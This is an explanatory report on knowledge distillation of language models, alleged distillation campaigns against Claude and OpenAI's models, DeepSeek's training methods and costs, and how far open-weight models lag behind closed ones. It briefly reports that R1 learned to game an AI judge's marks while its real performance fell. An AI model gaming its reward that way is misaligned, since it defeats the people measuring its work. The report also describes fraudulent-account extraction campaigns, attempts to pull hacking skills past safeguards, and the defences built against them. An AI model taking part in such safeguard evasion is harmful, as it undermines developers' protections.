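Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. They noticed that the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are informative too. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW might give a tiny probability that it is a garbage truck and a much smaller one that it is a carrot. The student can learn from these relative probabilities which things resemble one another, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

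A language model gives a probability for every word that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", only three words are possible, and the next word in the original text is "mat". Each training step changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for "mat" and 0 for the other two words. In distillation, the target for each word is the teacher's probability.

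| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push in ordinary training | Push in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| sofa | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.04 |
| moon | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Ordinary training lowers the probability of "sofa" as much as that of "moon", so the student needs many more sentences about cats to learn that "sofa" was a reasonable guess. With the teacher's probabilities, it learns this from one sentence.

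Training reduces the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

C(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

In the example, C starts at 0.90. The lowest it can go is 0.65, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Very small probabilities hardly affect this sum, so Hinton and colleagues flatten both sets of probabilities with a "temperature", T. If zᵢ is a network's raw score for word i, then

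qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the normal probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 56.7%, 36.5% and 6.8%, so "moon" counts for nearly seven times as much as before. Where the correct answer is known, the full loss also includes a term for it:

L = a·T²·C(p, q at temperature T) + (1 − a)·C(correct answer, q at temperature 1)

The best results usually came from putting most of the weight, a, on matching the teacher's outputs. Raising the temperature to T shrinks the gradients from this part of the loss by a factor of about T², and multiplying it by T² restores them.

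Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct answers alone, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single number that made it guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

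### Learning from text alone

A competitor who uses an API usually sees only the teacher's text, so it gets the word "mat" without learning that "sofa" came second. This matters less over many answers, because the teacher will choose "mat" about 70 times in 100 and "sofa" about 29 times. On average the student still learns the teacher's probabilities, but it needs more examples than if it saw them directly.

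Worked reasoning makes each example more useful. If the teacher answers only "408" when asked to multiply 17 by 24, the student may memorise the number. If the teacher writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, the student can learn a method that also works for 23 × 31, from small steps it can probably already do. A long solution may contain thousands of words to learn from, including places where the teacher goes back to correct a mistake.

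A competitor can also ask the teacher to invent practice problems or to mark the student's own answers, and then reward the student for good marks. The student doesn't copy the teacher's text in that case, but the companies that complain about distillation usually count this as distillation too.

### What students learned from ChatGPT

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Alpaca* how cheap the text-only method could be. For less than $600, they fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions with answers written by one of OpenAI's models. In their preliminary tests, the resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's. The Vicuna team claimed that its model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

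Closer testing didn't support these claims. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. The results looked surprisingly good at first. In blind comparisons, people rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models did no better than before the fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

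The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. Asked about a machine learning technique, one student gave a confident, well-organised answer that was entirely wrong. Non-experts often missed such errors.

Copying a narrow skill worked better. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test, then trained separate students on them. The table shows scores on that test.

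| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of this gain may come from the format of its answers, since the test counts only exact matches and a chatty answer can fail even when it contains the right name. That would also help explain why training on conversations lowered the scores.

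### What students learned from R1

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by fine-tuning six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and that model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school competition. The same base model solved 72.6% after distillation from R1.

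The two sets of results differ partly because DeepSeek's students trained on full solutions, with wrong ones filtered out, while the earlier students trained mostly on ordinary conversation. Mathematics also depends more on method than on knowing many facts, which may be why the 7-billion-weight student came close to R1 there but not on difficult science questions.

The R1 students also started from much stronger base models. Gudibande and colleagues thought fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expected imitation to work well between companies whose base models were about equally good. R1 fits that expectation, so distillation is much more useful to a follower that can pre-train or download a good model than to one starting with a weak model.

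Anthropic has more recently tested how well competitors could copy Claude. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on the company's defences, a student model that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student given only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The full reasoning clearly helps, but a student can evidently learn a good deal without it.

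Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that reasoning ability carries over to other subjects. In the company's research, distillation helped a model with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the examples contained little about either. Anthropic also found that its safeguards did not transfer. This seems to contradict Gudibande and colleagues, whose student models became less toxic and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Student models probably learn to refuse only from examples of refusals, and a competitor collecting solutions to programming problems has no reason to include any.

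### The accusations

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain AI-generated text. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning of its reasoning model, o1, which would have made that reasoning hard to copy directly. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

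In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it accused more companies, and most of the numbers were larger.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
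|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

An exchange does not necessarily produce a training example. Anthropic thinks Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, keeping at least some of them for training. If so, part of that traffic served customers who thought they were using a Chinese model.

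Nobody seriously disputes that distillation works, since DeepSeek published the models it distilled from R1 for anyone to test. The companies' names, the counts and the purposes depend on Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and information attached to the requests. It says some of that information matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. It also says it caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch.

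This account is detailed and plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports controls on chip exports to China, which it says distillation undermines. Even complete logs would be better evidence of what the companies collected than of how much it improved their models.

People also disagree about what is wrong with distillation. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's complaint in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Opening accounts under false names is clearly fraud. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is fairly harmless, with developers using a model to process and refine data they already have.

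### The American government's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies. Its main charge was that foreign organisations based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the organisations accountable. He acknowledged that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The memorandum gave official backing to the companies' accusations but gave outsiders little new evidence to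 check.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that intensified the argument in Washington. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

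Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List in response to the distillation claims. The list restricts what American companies may supply to the organisations on it.

### How much of the followers' progress does it explain?

Anthropic said in February that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on American models. The size of the alleged campaigns gives a rough check on this claim. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic first attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of that number. That is perhaps enough to improve a particular skill, but probably not to account for a leading model. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are nearly 190 times the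 800,000 used for R1's smaller models.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a huge and varied set of examples, closer in size to the text used for pre-training. By October 2026 Anthropic was refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, according to 许, while LLaMA's entire training text was 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens. Much of the refused traffic was presumably the distillers' own input, which software resends at each step of a long task. Still, the scale that seemed impractical in 2023 no longer looks out of reach for a large company.

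The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much further behind followers would be without distillation. Suppose distillation helps them as much as tripling their compute would, which is one reading of Epoch AI's guess of "several times". Losing it would add ln(3)/ln(g) years to the lag, where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. This is about six months if g is 9 and about three and a half months if g is 50, so a four-month lag would become seven to ten months. The threefold figure is a guess, and Interconnects expects the real gains to be very uneven. A company that lacks the means to train a particular skill may improve enormously at it with a little of the leader's data, but hardly at all at other skills.

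There is now a little evidence that distillation has become harder for one follower. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An anonymous source blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It did release GLM-5.4 that month, building on a model it already had.

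Distillation probably explains a good deal of how quickly followers pick up new skills such as long programming tasks. It explains much less of their pre-training, which they still have to pay for. Copying answers also limits a student model roughly to its teacher's level, so a company needs more than distillation to overtake the leader.

### Can developers limit it and still sell their models?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and separate software looks for attempts to extract the full version. Anthropic reports that this software wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Customers whose accounts look suspicious may also have to prove their identity.

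These measures also restrict honest customers. On several recent models, developers with new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that includes Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic admits affects some legitimate uses. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for what they use, so a company short of money has a reason to be less strict.

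A 99% cut in exchanges may do less than it seems to. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged exchanges would still be 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many exchanges contain no complete solution, but a follower that chooses its examples well may not need many.

Distillers blocked by one company's defences can also turn to another company. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude and to another American company's leading model, which they judged easier to exploit. API safeguards don't protect open-weight models, and anyone can read the full probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used from such models.

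Withholding a model has worked better so far. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public could not use. But a developer that withholds its best model from most customers loses income that could have paid for training the next one.

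## How did DeepSeek and other Chinese developers catch up?

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021 and turned its AI research into a separate company in May 2023. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that outside investors showed little interest because DeepSeek had no business model, so High-Flyer funded it.

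In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on most tests and came close to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Claude was clearly better at fixing software. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length. R1 roughly matched o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Both DeepSeek models became famous mainly for how little they seemed to have cost.

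### Where the $5.6 million came from

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying the number of chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training on long texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
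| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the number, but Epoch AI checked it and found it plausible. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so at the usual six operations per weight per token, training would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, the chips could have done more than four times as many in the hours DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

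The cost figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data collection, and any failed runs, which must have come before the final run because that run never had to go back to a saved copy of the model. Nor does it include the cost of the early R1-series model that supplied some of V3's post-training examples.

Renting chips for a training run is also much cheaper than buying them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, or eleven times the rent for the run.

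Outside estimates of the full cost differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Interconnects guesses that the experiments behind V3 used two to four times as much compute as the final run, or $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. The final run would then be 20 to 33% of the total, similar to MiniMax's 23% in Denain and Wu's comparison. Interconnects puts the cost of running the whole company closer to $500 million a year, but cautions that this estimate is based on little knowledge of business costs in China.

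Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They believe it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared those chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, so the $1.6 billion is not the price of V3.

The $5.6 million is roughly what someone would pay to rent the chips if they already had DeepSeek's code and data and made no mistakes. The rough figure of $500 million a year is a better guide to how many other companies could do what DeepSeek did.

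### How V3 saved compute

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 used little compute for a model of its ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took almost 12 times as many operations to train and scored slightly lower on MMLU (87.3% against 88.5%).

The largest reduction in computation came from using only part of the model for each token. Llama 3.1 uses all of its weights for every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which most of the 671 billion weights belong to small sub-networks called experts. Nearly every layer has 257 experts, one of which processes every token. The layer scores the other 256 for their fit with the current token, sends the token to the eight highest-scoring experts, and combines their outputs. Each token uses only 5.5% of the weights, so a conventional model of the same size would need about 18 times as much computation per token.

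This design works badly if most tokens go to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction, which slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after each training step.

DeepSeek also spread the experts over many chips, and moving data between them was slow. Epoch AI roughly estimates that handling this traffic naively could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and kept the chips calculating while data was in transit.

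V3 also needs much less memory for earlier text. A model refers back to earlier text as it writes, so it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer. With V3's dimensions, the standard method would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helped with training R1, because the model had to write millions of practice answers.

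The last big saving came from low-precision arithmetic. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each number in a network. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits can represent only 256 values. If the software scales a large table of numbers to fit the biggest one, a single extreme value can make thousands of small ones round to zero. DeepSeek divided its tables into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an extreme value affected only its own block. It kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

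### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer and programming tasks with automatic tests, and rewarding correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned from these rewards without any worked examples.

For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward, r. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

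A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

It makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works much better on a model that is already good, which is why R1 depended on V3.

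PPO, the usual method at the time, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. This network is typically about as large as the model. Comparing attempts within a group makes the second network unnecessary.

On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it rechecked its work more often. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek added some readable examples and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, and o1 scored 79.2%. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six.

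All this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million. The $294,000 is small because it leaves out the cost of V3 and the preparatory experiments. Newspapers that reported it as the full cost of R1 made the same mistake as those that had reported $5.6 million as the full cost of V3.

The method is limited because no program can check whether an essay is good. DeepSeek used another model to judge such tasks, but with too much of this training, R1 learned to get higher marks while its real performance fell. DeepSeek therefore used the judge's marks as rewards only in the last 400 steps.

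### Which ideas were new?

DeepSeek had published several of these methods before V3, and others came from Western researchers. (V3 also learned to predict the token after next as well as the next one, which gives it more to learn from the same text.)

| Method | Earlier publication | What DeepSeek added in V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Other researchers from 2017; DeepSeek's version in 2024 | Balancing the experts mostly without a penalty, in a very large model |
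| Compressed memory | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Little |
| Predicting two tokens | Meta researchers, 2024 | A modified version on a larger scale |
| 8-bit training | Several groups, on smaller models | Separate scales for small blocks; the first published use in a very large model |
| Comparing groups of attempts | DeepSeek's mathematics model, 2024 | Long reasoning learned from correct answers alone |

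Some of this was new only to the public. Patel and colleagues report that leading American companies had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that a model could learn to reason at length, although the company hadn't explained how. But DeepSeek clearly did more than copy, since it had spent a year developing most of the ingredients. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy its improvements almost immediately.

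They also thought DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly because training models to reason was new and the first improvements were cheap. They expected the gap to widen once the leaders spent more on this training. There is little sign of that so far, since the best open-weight models were still about four months behind in early 2026.

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, investors sold technology shares and Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of its value in a day, according to TechSpot. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier.

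### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was pre-trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That took roughly 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as V3 but well under a tenth of what xAI used for Grok-3 more than a year earlier. DeepSeek said V4 "falls marginally short" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (Fortune, 2026). Huawei's chips played some part in the training, but nobody outside knows how large a part (Quartz, 2026).

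By then DeepSeek had several Chinese rivals of similar ability. Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud computing company, develops the Qwen models, which other developers often build on. Four of the six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers were Qwen models. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, which scored close to the best closed American models. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* says this result undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind.

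Moonshot has since gone furthest. By April 2026 it had raised more than $1.2 billion in its two latest funding rounds, at a valuation of $18 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). In July it launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. K3 takes the mixture-of-experts idea further than V3, using 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or 1.8%, compared with 3.1% for V3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that the new design gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute.

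Moonshot then gave K3 more post-training and launched the result, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 that day on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Moonshot published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can gain from post-training without paying to pre-train a new model.

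### Why do these companies give their weights away?

Free weights are good publicity for a little-known company that needs people to try its model. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time its paper appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Open weights also help with foreign customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company, because those customers can run the model on their own machines.

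Outsiders also do useful work on open models. For example, TrendForce reports that the Chinese chip company Cambricon adapted a free program for running language models so that V4 would work on its chips from the day of release, and that it published the code.

The developer may lose few sales by releasing a model's weights. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, far too much for an ordinary computer, and Interconnects expected most people to use DeepSeek's website or API. Other companies can host the model and compete on price, but DeepSeek had little profit to lose. It charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1's, and Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin.

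This incentive could weaken as the companies find paying customers. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million tokens of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, whereas R1 cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as o1. The companies and models differ, but a developer that can charge half of Anthropic's price has more to lose from rivals who host its model for less. Moonshot's investors will also want a return, having valued it at $18 billion when its yearly revenue had only recently passed $100 million. Meta was in a similar position when it stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

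So far Moonshot has compromised by selling K3.1 Pro through its API for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also cut hacking material from the model's training data before the release. If open models become dangerous enough, a company might keep the full version to itself and publish a weaker one.

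### What a follower still needs

Followers avoid much of the risk that leaders take. Before o1, a company that spent heavily on teaching models to reason might have got nothing for it. After o1, everyone knew it could work, and Interconnects expected many teams to build something similar for a tenth of the cost. Followers can also buy chips and use free software that earlier developers have tested at scale. Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure with K3, including code for moving data between experts, so the next follower may not have to write that code.

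But not everyone can build another V3 from DeepSeek's publications. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its training code, and that replicating the model without them would cost far more than the chip-hours alone. He thought only three to five other AI laboratories had done this kind of engineering well.

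People who can build competitive language models are scarce and expensive to hire. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. DeepSeek also needed enough chips to run large experiments alongside the final training run, and American export controls make those chips harder for Chinese companies to get.

Thousands of companies could spend $5.6 million, but far fewer can spend $500 million a year on a model they will give away. Perhaps ten Chinese developers are near the frontier. Some are specialists, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, and others are large companies with money from another business, such as Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. Even Meituan, best known for food delivery, has released a model with 1.6 trillion weights, as large as DeepSeek's V4. So a rich company from outside the AI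 industry can still join the followers if it can get the chips and hire the people.

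## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

A follower's lag at release is the number of days since the release of the first leading model that scored at least as well on the same test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures lag with an index that combines many tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so open-weight models were 64 days behind. By 3 December they were 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since.

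Several other well-known open-weight models were further behind when they came out. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026.

The lag is smallest on the day a follower releases a model, and it can grow until the next release. K3's weights came out about 100 days before K3.1 Pro's. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag grew from 95 days to about 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64, and it averaged nearly five months over that period. The lag also depends on which release date is used, since K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when Moonshot launched it through its API.

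### Looking back and looking forward

Each of these figures gives the age of the leading model that a follower has just matched. Someone preparing for a dangerous new ability instead needs to estimate how long followers will take to match today's best model.

The two ways of measuring the lag can give very different results. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 on MMLU 16 months after GPT-4's release, but by Raschka's index it was only 71 days behind the frontier, because the closed models of early 2024 were not much better than GPT-4.

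A forward-looking lag can only be forecast until the follower catches up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores to estimate when they would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from the general public. The forecast was March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months.

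Followers may have been quicker than forecast. The open model K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. If that estimate is right, an open model reached Mythos Preview's level within seven months, though the forecast used a different index.

### Three months or ten?

Other measurements of the lag range from three to ten months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated most of them on that newer model. A study on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results from 17 benchmarks.

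| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open and closed models, 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
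| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open and closed models, 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 against closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 3 months |

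Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

A rough check supports the longer figure. The open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

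Epoch AI and CAISI both combine benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit the results. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scales ability scores so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and DeepSeek V4, released a day later, scored 800. V4 would therefore succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

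### Public and private tests

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on the one benchmark where it checked, which suggests DeepSeek hadn't invented its scores. V4 scored high on well-known science and mathematics tests but much worse on some tests that outsiders can't download. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

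The LessWrong study found the same pattern across many models. For each benchmark, it set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long it took an open model to reach each level after a closed model first did. The lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

Developers of open models probably tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Exaggeration of reported scores is a less likely explanation. A comparison by the research programme SPAR (2026) found that developers reported scores on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, and that this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

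Private tests can also make the lag look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may have faults that lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has seen most of them, which may give its models an advantage. One private test, by METR, gives a much shorter lag. It estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can finish half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's results to calculate a lag of about 4.4 months, though Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and describes its calculation as simplified.

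For general ability in the first half of 2026, six to eight months seems a better estimate of the lag than four. The longer lag also makes the followers' speed easier to explain. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, the lag formula with g = 9 leaves a factor of nearly five unexplained if the lag is four months, but only 2.3 if it is eight.

### Why studies disagree about the trend

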